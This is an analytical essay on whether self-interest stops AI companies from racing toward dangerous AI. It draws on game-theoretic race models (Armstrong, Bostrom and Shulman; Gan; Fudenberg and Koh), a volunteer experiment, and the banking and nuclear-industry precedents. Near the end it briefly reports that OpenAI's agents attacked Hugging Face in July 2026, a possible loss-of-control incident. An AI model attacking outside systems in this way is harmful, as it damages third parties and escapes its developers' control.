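In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) says he would clearly accept a one-year delay in AI development that cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points. He would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom faster medical progress might have saved would die in the meantime.

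Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives a lower total, about 620 million in ten years, but Barnett's conclusions still follow. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 62 million deaths, or about 0.8 percent of the world's 8 billion people. Counting only the lives of people alive today, a year's delay is therefore worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

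Barnett does not think it would. He considers the risk very low, and believes that technologies become safer when people use them widely and fix the faults that appear, citing anaesthesia as one example. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same example to argue the opposite. Anaesthetists had plenty of practice, but for more than two decades their patients' death rate stayed about a hundred times higher than it later became, apparently because doctors had got used to it. Simple monitoring standards then brought it down in the 1980s. The history supports Barnett's view that people learn from experience, but it also shows that they can take a long time to act on it. Anaesthetists always had more patients to learn from, but there would be none after an extinction.

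Even if Barnett is right that this is an ordinary disagreement, that does not support the claim that self-interest will restrain developers. People who disagree about housing policy can vote on it, but when any of several companies can launch a dangerous system, the company least worried about the danger can make the decision for everyone.

### Why fear may not work

Yudkowsky and Soares think game theory only partly explains the behavior described so far. A cynic could argue that an engineer at OpenAI may think AI will probably kill everyone and that resigning would hardly change the odds, so he might as well take the large salary and the chance of being on the winning side. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some people at AI companies say this openly, but they think it is "somewhat overdoing things" as an explanation of how most of the companies behave.

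They point out that inventors have often harmed themselves through ordinary carelessness or delusion. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. The chemist Thomas Midgley poisoned himself with the lead he insisted was safe. Neither man gained anything by misjudging the danger. A few cases can't show how common such mistakes are, but they do show that people can be wrong even when they have a strong personal interest in being right.

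Yudkowsky and Soares suggest several reasons why AI leaders might make the same mistake. Founders of new companies tend to be optimists, and some become attached to one appealing idea of why the hard problems will turn out to be easy. People in the industry have also got used to exchanging estimates of the chance of doom as small talk. Above all, Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many leaders who talk about extinction don't believe in it the way they believe they should look before crossing the road. They find no grief or horror in Altman's remark about great companies, and guess that someone who really imagined his friends and their children dead would not have put it that way.

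They admit that this is guesswork about other people's minds. Someone can joke about a thing that frightens him. Still, if they are right, a leader could sincerely tell an interviewer that the risk was 25% and make decisions as though it were close to zero. Raising his estimate to 40% might then change very little beyond what he says in interviews.

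## How competition changes the calculation

A leader who fully believes in the danger may still go ahead if a rival would build the system anyway. In his 2025 exchange with Barnett, Carl Shulman argued that a company in a race weighs only the risk it adds to what its competitors are already taking, because its leaders could also be killed by a competitor's system. But the company alone gains from being ahead. Shulman noted that a company whose models are a few months behind may lose money selling access to them while its competitors earn margins of 50%. Accepting slightly more risk could then make the difference between large profits and bankruptcy.

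### A rival who would build it anyway

The executive in the earlier example valued her present life at 1 and life after her company's success at *G*. When *G* was 1.25, she accepted any risk below 20%. Suppose she now has a rival who will build the system if she doesn't, with a 20% chance of killing everyone. Life after his success is worth only 1.1 to her, because he would get most of the money and influence. Staying out is then worth 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 to her, where before it was worth 1. If she can finish first, she goes ahead when

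(1 − *r*)*G* > 0.88

Her limit rises from 20% to about 30%. With a *G* of 2, it rises from 50% to 56%.

A developer may dislike the prospect of a rival's success because she distrusts him, not because she wants the money. According to Shulman, Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI in large part because he feared what Google's leaders would do with AGI. If she valued her rival's success as highly as her own, the highest risk she would accept would be exactly 20%, and she would go ahead only if her system was safer than his. Shulman suspects that people find it easy to believe their own company's system is safer.

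The rival can make the same calculation about her. If he has the same values and expects her to take a 30% risk, he will accept up to 38%. Her limit then rises to 45%, his to 52% and hers to 58%. Each step adds less than ten percentage points, but together they nearly triple the risk. A real company would take the extra risk only if it gained speed, for instance by skipping tests, so the escalation would stop once there were no tests or other precautions left to skip. The escalation could also start from a high level. Shulman worries that the least concerned company will take a large risk without noticing, and that the others will then compare themselves with it.

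Shulman claims that most leaders who expect to build AGI would like to take a year or two for safety testing when they get close, but that competition will stop them. He does not think the companies secretly want to abandon AI, and he would not want a permanent ban himself, even though he puts the chance of a disaster above 10%.

### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

Shulman had helped to develop a mathematical version of this argument more than a decade earlier in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams racing to build the first AI. Later models of AI races build on this one, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its rules. Each team has some level of capability and decides how much safety to sacrifice for speed. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's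 level of safety determines the chance of avoiding a disaster. If there is a disaster, every team gets nothing. If there isn't, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is how much they mind losing.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and one is ahead by 0.2. Safety ranges from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (no risk). If the leader chooses a safety level *s*, the other team can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − 0.2. Overtaking is worth about *s* − 0.2 to that team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the share of a safe outcome's value that a team loses if its rival wins. The leader can therefore stay ahead only if *es* is at most 0.2. When *e* is 0.5, the leader's safety level can be at most 0.4, which means at least a 60% chance of disaster.

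The same team could be perfectly safe with a lead of 0.5, but without a lead it would have to abandon all safety precautions, even though disaster would then be certain. The more the teams hate to lose, the bigger the lead they need to be safe.

*Racing to the precipice* also concludes that a disaster becomes more likely when more teams compete and, more surprisingly, when teams know more about their rivals. Two teams that know they are level will give up all safety precautions, whereas teams that don't know might keep some in the hope that they are well ahead.

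*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the more extreme argument that a catastrophe which would hit every competitor has no effect on their decisions. If the world is equally likely to end whether the executive or her rival builds the system, the danger gives her no reason to stay out, however terrible it is, because her restraint would not reduce it. But if her own research adds to the danger, she has some reason to slow down, and the strength of that reason depends on how much danger it adds.

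### Gan's price for a month's delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much a month's delay would have to improve safety before a company would accept it. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each devote a fixed share of their computing power, which they choose, to making models more capable. They use another 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. If each company devotes half its computing power to making models more capable, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan takes both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as illustrative.

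Gan measures the danger as a cumulative hazard, *H*, where the chance of avoiding catastrophe is *e*^(−*H*) (*e* is about 2.718). Cutting *H* by 0.01 raises that chance by about 1% of its value, for example from 25% to 25.25%.

Delay reduces the hazard because safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives, but it also makes people live with dangerous AI for longer. When the companies are racing, an extra month of learning cuts the hazard by about 11% and the extra month of exposure adds nearly 3%, for a net benefit of about 8.3%.

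Suppose each company is worth $1 trillion if there is no catastrophe, and the most successful one gains another $3 trillion. (The amounts are invented, but Gan uses the same ratio.) Each company has a one in three chance of gaining the extra $3 trillion, so its expected value if there is no catastrophe is $2 trillion.

If one company waits a month while the other two carry on, it loses money in two ways. It gets everything a month later, which costs it 0.25%, or $5 billion, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3% to about 31.7%, which costs it $50 billion. Its delay reduces the hazard by only a third as much as a month's delay by all three would, because the other two are still adding to the danger. To be worth $55 billion to the company, its own delay must reduce the hazard by 2.75%. The company therefore waits only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the hazard by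 three times as much, or 8.3%.

If speed did not affect the company's chance of winning the prize, waiting would cost it only $5 billion, and a 0.75% cut in hazard would be enough to justify the wait. A common rule that made all three companies wait would leave their chances of winning unchanged and achieve the full reduction in hazard. They would then gain from any month of waiting that cut the hazard by more than 0.25%, whereas racing companies need a cut 33 times as large.

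For *N* companies, the condition for accepting a month's delay in the race is

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

*V* is how much waiting the month would reduce the hazard if every company did it, and *r* is the monthly discount rate of 0.25%. *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value, here one half, and *κ* is how strongly arriving early improves a company's odds of winning the prize. Gan sets *κ* at 0.075, so a company that arrives a year before two rivals who arrive together has a 55% chance of winning. The first term comes to 0.75% and the second to 7.5%.

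These requirements lead to very different speeds:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
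| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so by the end of the 69 months, even 0.06% of a company's chips would be more powerful than all the chips it owned at the start.

In Gan's figures, the share of the risk that comes from the prize depends on which problem is fixed first. Making the prize independent of speed first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule. If each company instead starts by counting all the hazard that its research adds for the whole industry, the risk falls to 33%, and the prize explains only the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two problems multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the hazard it adds needs three times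 as much safety to make up for every dollar it loses by waiting, including the dollars it loses by missing the prize.

More safety research alone does not solve the problem. If every company has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the racing companies respond by raising capability research to the remaining 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed to the same safety spending would lower the risk to 4%. Gan therefore does not expect the White House accord of September 2026 to slow the race, because it audits safety but does not regulate speed.

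### One company that slows down alone

If one of the three companies slows to the common rule's speed on its own, its rivals cut research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. If one company slows less, cutting research to 10% of its computing power, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three did the same.

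A company that slowed down alone would also make its rivals safer at its own expense. With the dollar amounts above, Gan's formulas give each of the three companies an expected value of about $480 billion if they all race, after allowing for the risk of catastrophe and the wait. If one company slowed down alone, the world would be safer, but that company would have about a 1% chance of winning the prize and its expected value would drop to about $375 billion. Each rival's would rise to about $1 trillion. If all three slowed down, each would be worth nearly $1.6 trillion, so they would all gain from a rule requiring everyone to slow down, even though none of them would do so alone.

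Rivals do not always slow down when one company does. In Gan's model, they would respond to a small slowdown by speeding up if the prize were smaller compared with the rest of the companies' value.

In Gan's model, publishing everything would work as well as a common rule. If every company released its capability findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and each company's research would bring the same danger closer for all of them. They would then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them. Real open-source releases come late, leave some research out, and reach foreign rivals, who are not in the model.

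### Gan's assumptions

Gan's working paper has not gone through peer review. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and reports having checked all the output.

The biggest weakness is that Gan assumes the racing speed rather than predicting it. Gan starts with companies spending half their computing power on research, then chooses the value of *κ* that makes this their best choice. The calculation therefore shows how strong the prize must be if companies race that fast under a 75% risk, but it can't show that they will. Company leaders may also race because they think the risk is much lower, in which case a weaker prize would be enough.

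In the model, the companies also earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period. Counting that income could weaken the race, because chips used for research can't serve customers, or strengthen it, because customers leave for better AI models. Each company also chooses one speed and keeps it, so it can't slow down when a rival does.

Delay helps only if safety researchers make progress in the meantime. If they learned nothing, each extra month would only prolong exposure to risk, and even a common rule would not slow development.

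### The number of companies

In Gan's model, going from three companies to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%, because each company has fewer rivals to take the prize from and bears more of the hazard it adds. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competition increases the risk. Gan gives every new company its own supply of chips, whereas this paper divides a fixed pool of resources among the companies, and each splits its share between speed and safety. With more companies, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause doom.

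They also find that a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to make them worse off. In a UChicago Harris article (2026), Wioletta Dziuda attributes this to the fact that "other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hurt a company whether it took part or not, so it may as well try to win.

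The executive's calculation gives the same result. If her rival will build the system with a 40% risk, staying out is worth 0.66 to her, while building it first at the same risk is worth 0.75. So she builds it, although both would have preferred a world without it, which was worth 1.

The critical number also affects whether governments should restrict companies' computing power. In the model, more resources always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer when there are few companies, because each can devote more to safety, but more dangerous when there are many. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This would be unusual for a competition regulator, since competition usually benefits consumers.

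Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic than Gan about a company that slows down alone. According to UChicago Harris, a company that convincingly commits to more safety and a slower pace should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's example, the rivals did slow down, but too little to compensate the company that went first. A company that will lose a great deal of money by keeping its commitment may also struggle to convince anyone that it will keep it.

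### When danger stops the race

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) provides the best theoretical support for the claim that self-interest restrains developers. It finds that two companies that care only about profit can stop racing without any law if the danger is high enough. In this model, the companies watch each other and can change speed at any moment, while in Gan's model they choose a speed once.

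In the model, safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a company can at full speed. The leading company's technology poses no danger as long as it does not get ahead of safety research. Once it does, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both companies' profits. Each company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

Suppose a year of racing raises a company's own profits by 10% and lowers its rival's by 5%, and safety research advances at half the speed of a racing company. If both companies race, their profits grow by about 5% a year. If both slow to the pace of safety research, their profits grow by 2.5%. For simplicity, suppose also that the risk of disaster is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety research.

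If that risk is below 2.5% a year, the companies race, because they would lose more growth by slowing to the pace of safety research than they stand to lose from the danger. If it is above 5%, racing all the time is no longer a stable outcome. A leading company that slows down gives up half of its 10% growth, which is worth doing to avoid a risk of more than 5%, even if its rival keeps racing. Between 2.5% and 5%, both racing and slowing down are stable outcomes. Each company would prefer that both slow down, but will race if it expects the other to.

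These companies lose only their own profits in a disaster. If their owners also cared about staying alive or about other people, the companies would stop racing at a lower level of risk.

But the companies in the model know how dangerous the technology is, whereas real companies disagree about this, and the least worried may end up in the lead. A company already far ahead of safety research may also keep racing because it would have to wait too long for the research to catch up. So even high risk may not stop a race that is well under way.

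Secrecy is another problem. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a company could race in private for months while appearing to keep pace. By the time a rival noticed, the company would have a lasting lead. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is in the middle range, cooperation lasts only if the delay before rivals notice is short enough. Independent evaluators who worked inside the companies and reported on unreleased models could shorten that delay.

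Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous in a model where each team decides only once. A team that learns a rival is close knows how much safety it must sacrifice to win. When companies can respond to each other, the same information allows each to slow down without fear that the other will secretly pull ahead.

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use his answer in *Racing to Ruin* to introduce a model of two companies that can each stop permanently. Once the danger is high enough compared with the profit from continuing, each wants to stop only if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both will stop by a definite point. If each is slow to find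 out, they may race until disaster strikes, because neither can count on the other to follow in time.

Whether the companies stop also depends on trust, because each may suspect that the other is reckless and will never stop. If that suspicion is strong enough, they always race until the disaster, but with moderate trust they may stop at once or never. In that case, speeding up detection can make the outcome worse before further gains in speed make it better. A company that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait, and if both wait, neither stops.

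### A race between paid volunteers

None of these models shows what people do in a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited volunteers online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. Their analysis covers 338 people. In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in every round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

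The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two players split the points if they tied. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. Depending on the group, a player who always chose Unsafe faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance.

In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. In the 90% group, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect only about 7 each. But a player who stayed Safe against an Unsafe opponent would get about 5, and a single Unsafe move was enough to win the prize against an opponent who always chose Safe.

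Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. They also measured each person's general willingness to gamble, which did not predict who chose Unsafe.

The opponent's previous choice was a much better predictor. When a player was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe nearly doubled if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later. The reaction to opponents' choices looks a lot like Shulman's account, in which each competitor responds to the risk that the others take.

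The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player had chosen Unsafe, being ahead no longer had this effect. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, which makes a chance finding more likely.

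In the experiment, a player's recklessness could ruin only that player, and only after winning or tying, so the loser was safe from the winner's risks. Losing wouldn't protect a company in an AI race that could end in extinction. The volunteers also played for small sums against one stranger for a few minutes, while a company's board has more time to think. Still, players in the 90% group bore the full loss from a setback and often chose Unsafe anyway. Making companies bear more of the harm they cause may therefore reduce risk-taking less than the formulas predict if the companies are mainly reacting to each other.

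### Barnett on the size of the gap

Barnett replies to Shulman that competition probably does not push AI development far beyond the pace that would be best for society. He argues that most people who run large technology companies are conventional chief executives, like Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella, who want profits and market share and would not accept a much higher risk of extinction to dominate the world. Shulman agrees that many of them see AI purely as a business and adds that they don't really believe in AGI.

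Barnett also points out that export controls, tariffs and regulation can slow AI down too much. A politician who imposes them gets the credit, while the harm from slower progress is spread across everyone. This could offset some of the pressure to race, but it may not fully cancel it, and a tariff on chips does little to make the companies that still have chips more careful.

Gan's model shows that companies can race dangerously even if their leaders don't want to dominate the world. The companies in the model want only money, yet they race at a speed that carries a 75% risk, which a common rule would cut to 6%. The rule makes less difference if racing is less dangerous. If racing carried a 25% risk, the rule would cut it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

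Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although Gan thinks the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. Scaling Gan's hazard down so that an 18-month takeoff carries a 5% risk gives a result much closer to Barnett's view. Racing companies would complete the takeoff in 14.6 months, with a risk of about 6%, and a common rule would lengthen it to only about 22 months, with a risk of about 4%. If an 18-month takeoff carried a 1% risk, the common rule would not slow the companies at all.

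So if the danger is small, Barnett could be right that the gap is small too. But Gan's common rule maximises the companies' own value and leaves out the lives of everyone else. In the 5% case, it lowers the risk by two percentage points and adds less than eight months' delay. If we count only people alive today and assume AI could prevent every death, a delay of that length needs to lower the chance of extinction by about half a percentage point to be worthwhile. By that standard, the race would still be too fast, even at a level of risk that many AI researchers consider realistic.

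## Banks before 2008 and nuclear operators after 1979

Much of the banking industry came close to collapse in 2008, even though banks had most of the reasons for caution that people now attribute to AI companies. A bank that lent recklessly could lose its shareholders' money, its chief executive usually owned a lot of its shares, and a general collapse would ruin its customers.

Alan Greenspan ran the Federal Reserve, the American central bank and a major bank regulator, for more than eighteen years, and he had trusted banks' self-interest more than almost anyone in power. On 23 October 2008, five weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, he testified before a House of Representatives committee. In *Testimony of Dr. Alan Greenspan* (2008), he wrote that people who had relied on lenders' self-interest to protect shareholders, himself especially, were in "a state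 of shocked disbelief". According to the record published by the U.S. Congress, he told the committee's chairman that he had "made a mistake in presuming" that self-interest made banks the best protectors of their own shareholders. He had presumed this because loan officers knew far more about their borrowers than the Fed's best regulators did. People make a similar argument about AI developers, who know more about their models than any government does.

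Greenspan thought he had been only partially wrong, and said that most derivatives markets still worked well. But his mistake is a serious problem for the claim that self-interest restrains companies, because he had relied on banks only to protect their own shareholders. Externalities are harms to other people, so they can't explain why a bank would ruin itself.

Greenspan gave two explanations in his testimony for why lenders took such risks. Many sold their mortgages on so quickly that they thought their own capital was never at risk, so they had no incentive to check whether borrowers could repay. Banks also underestimated the danger because their risk models mostly used data from the previous two decades, which had been unusually good. Greenspan wanted to make companies that packaged mortgages for sale keep a meaningful part of them. That would strengthen the incentive to check borrowers,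 but it wouldn't deter a bank that sincerely believed the mortgages were safe.

Banks also overrode warnings. Clayton Holdings checked samples of mortgages for banks before they packaged the loans into securities. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, Clayton rejected 28% of the mortgages it reviewed between January 2006 and June 2007, and the banks accepted 39% of those rejected. Some of these decisions may have been sensible, since a very strict standard also excludes good loans. But Clayton's Keith Johnson concluded that banks often accepted rejected mortgages because the lender might otherwise sell to a competitor.

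Some companies ignored or removed the people who were most worried. Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored mortgage company, fired its chief risk officer partly because he objected to looser lending standards. The chief executive who fired him later admitted that the risk officer had foreseen the market better than most of his colleagues. Lehman's executive committee excluded the firm's risk officer when it decided to buy a major stake in a large apartment company near the top of the market.

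### Prince's dancing remark

In July 2007 Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, told the *Financial Times* that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance." He was talking about loans to private equity firms that were buying companies, though people often quote the remark as if it were about subprime mortgages. Naked Capitalism's *Citigroup's Chuck Prince confirms that risky behavior drives out prudent* (2010) interprets it as an admission that risky behaviour wins when markets reward risk.

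Prince later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that no single bank could credibly have backed away from this lending, and that he had therefore suggested that regulators tighten standards for all of them. A developer in a race is in the same position. It would accept a common rule but sees no point in holding back alone. Prince had an obvious reason to give this account after the crisis, though.

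Competition may have kept Citigroup lending, but Prince also thought the bank had more time than it did. Time reported that, in the same interview, he said the boom would end at some point. But he said the trouble in subprime mortgages would not disrupt it because so much money was available. The market for packaged buyout loans seized up that summer.

### What executives took out of Bear Stearns and Lehman

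Many commentators concluded that bankers must have made an honest mistake, because they lost so much of their own money. James Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns until January 2008, held shares worth $963 million at their peak in 2007. He got $61 million for them when JPMorgan bought the bank in March 2008. Richard Fuld of Lehman lost $931 million, measured from the peak.

But these losses leave out what the executives had already taken out. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2009), in *The Wages of Failure*, added up the cash bonuses and share sales of the five top executives at each bank from 2000 to 2008:

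| | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from shares and options | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Total taken out | about $1.4 billion | about $1 billion |
| Value of their holdings in early 2000 | about $800 million | about $600 million |

On these figures, Bear Stearns' executives finished about $600 million ahead and Lehman's about $400 million, while shareholders who held on throughout lost most of their money. Neither bank took back any bonuses when the profits that had justified them disappeared.

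Reckless lending could be worthwhile for an executive even if he dreads a collapse. Suppose a strategy lets him take out an extra $40 million a year but has a 5% chance each year of wiping out the $500 million of shares he still holds. The risk costs him an average of $25 million a year, so he gains $15 million a year overall. If the same strategy earns shareholders an extra $1 billion a year but a collapse would cost them $30 billion, the risk costs them an average of $1.5 billion a year, which is more than they gain.

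Bebchuk and colleagues don't claim that executives reasoned this way. They accept that the executives did not foresee the collapse, since otherwise they would have sold all their shares, and that the executives would have made much more if their banks had survived. They conclude that the losses do not rule out bad incentives.

### Banks whose chief executives had more to lose

If bad incentives caused the losses, banks should have done better when their chief executives had more of their own wealth at stake. Fahlenbrach and Stulz tested this on American banks in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2010). The typical chief executive's shares and options were worth more than eight times his total pay for 2006, so a fall in the share price could easily cost him more than a year's pay.

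Banks whose chief executives had more at stake did worse. A stake one standard deviation larger was associated with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower in 2007 and 2008, and a return on equity 10.5 points lower in 2008. Large cash bonuses and stock options, which many people blamed for the crisis, had no clear connection with poor results. The chief executives did not sell their shares before or during the crisis.

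According to slides by Stulz (2012), the two largest stakes belonged to Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns, and Fuld, who ran Lehman. Cayne's was worth $1,062 million and Fuld's $911.5 million, so they were the bankers with the most to lose.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the chief executives probably took risks that they believed were good for shareholders, which supports the explanation that they were mistaken. But a large stake may partly be a result of risky lending, because aggressive lending in a boom raises a bank's share price and so the value of its chief executive's shares. Shareholders may also want too much risk, since they keep the profits while limited liability leaves the largest losses to creditors and taxpayers. A chief executive who faithfully serves shareholders could therefore put everyone else at risk.

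Bhagat and Bolton (2011) present the two studies as opposing views of the crisis, but both could be right. Cayne and Fuld could have had bad incentives over eight years and still have been sincerely wrong about 2008. The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If executives gamble because they can take money out early, requiring them to hold their shares longer would help. If they sincerely underestimate the danger, giving them more to lose won't help, and someone outside the company has to check their judgement.

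Both problems could affect an AI company whose shares trade on a stock market. Its executives could sell some of their shares in good years and keep the money if an accident later hurt the company. However, nobody could keep the money after human extinction, so early selling is a weaker explanation for taking that risk. Mistaken beliefs are at least as worrying with extinction as they were in banking, because banks had decades of data on mortgages and still misjudged the risk, while AI developers have no past case of human extinction to learn from.

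### Three Mile Island and the operators' institute

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Little radiation got out, but the clean-up took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion.

A similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier. The operators there realised in time what had gone wrong, but nobody made sure that the staff at Three Mile Island learned from it. After the accident, a presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards. In December 1979 the electricity companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do this.

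The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute in his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the risk that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. A company could run its own reactors perfectly and still lose them because another company was careless. INPO gave the operators a way to reduce this risk by making one another careful.

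INPO sends a team of inspectors to each plant about every two years. Some of them work for other electricity companies, so they know what a well-run control room looks like. The team watches the staff at work for a couple of weeks, and INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the grades, but it shares them with the companies' chief executives at a private annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues whose reactors he is endangering.

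Bad grades can also cost money. The companies jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires them to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Trout proposes a similar mutual for AI companies. American law also makes every reactor owner contribute if an accident at another company's plant costs more than that plant's own insurance will pay.

Even so, peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little in response. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. The company's top executives left only after the shutdown, soon after INPO's president had written to the board that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry.

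American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, largely because they spent less time shut down, and none has melted down since Three Mile Island. How much INPO contributed to these improvements is hard to tell, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and in the 1990s many companies came under more commercial pressure to keep their reactors running.

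The system also missed at least one very dangerous fault. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. The NRC had wanted an inspection by the end of 2001, but the plant's owner persuaded it to wait until February 2002.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried something similar without inspectors. In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and the disaster damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. In 1988 the main American trade association required its members to join Responsible Care, a programme with codes of practice on pollution, plant safety and emergency planning.

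A failure by one of its members could also hurt the others, but members reported on their own progress. In the programme's first decade, the association did not require outside inspections or expel anyone for breaking the codes. A company could therefore benefit from the programme's reputation without following its codes.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used official data on chemical plants' toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to test whether the programme reduced pollution. The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business. After the programme began, they cleaned up more slowly than companies that had not joined. King and Lenox concluded that an industry struggles to police itself if it can't punish members who break the rules.

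The programme seems to have done more to prevent accidents. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran found in 2013 that it reduced accidents at members' plants. This may be because an explosion makes the news and embarrasses the whole industry, while few people notice a slow fall in emissions. If so, AI developers might police each other fairly well on break-ins and outages but do much less about harms that nobody can trace.

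### Which conditions hold for AI developers

Nuclear operators were lucky in their first big accident, because it destroyed an expensive reactor and terrified the public without killing anyone. AI developers may have had a similar accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But an industry can ignore a warning, as nuclear operators did after a valve stuck at Davis-Besse in 1977. AI developers might also never get a warning they could act on, if the first serious loss of control killed everyone.

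INPO had more than fifty member companies at the start. There are far fewer frontier AI developers, and their chief executives could easily meet in one room. However, a reactor takes years to license and build, so nuclear operators knew well in advance who could cause the next accident. An AI developer could emerge in a country whose companies had not joined a similar body, and an accident it caused would damage the members' reputation just as much.

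AI development is also harder to inspect than a nuclear plant. A reactor stays in one place, and an experienced engineer can see whether its staff follow procedures and maintain its valves. Anthropic has promised to let in outside evaluators, who could see unreleased models but would lack INPO's detailed knowledge of good practice. Engineers in 1979 broadly understood why a reactor core melts, but nobody can yet say reliably which training methods would produce a dangerous model.

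The nuclear institute also had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant. Banking shows that having a regulator is not enough. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that American supervisors had relied heavily on banks' own risk management. Lehman's main regulator knew that the bank was breaking its own risk limits but did not stop it. The mortgage lender Countrywide changed regulators after an internal paper noted that the new one was less intrusive.

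AI developers have less to fear from a regulator than nuclear operators did. No American agency licenses frontier models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. When the government made Anthropic restrict access to its top models, it did so to keep foreigners from using them, not to enforce a safety standard. If an AI institute found a developer as badly run as the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, it might have no regulator to turn to.

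The most important difference may be competition. The companies that founded INPO mostly had local monopolies, so they didn't risk losing customers by teaching each other how to run a reactor. State regulators often let them pass the cost of safety on to customers. In the survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated competition between AI developers or states among the most severe of 24 AI risks over five years. They also judged that users and the general public were the most vulnerable to AI risks, while developers and governments were the most responsible for dealing with them.

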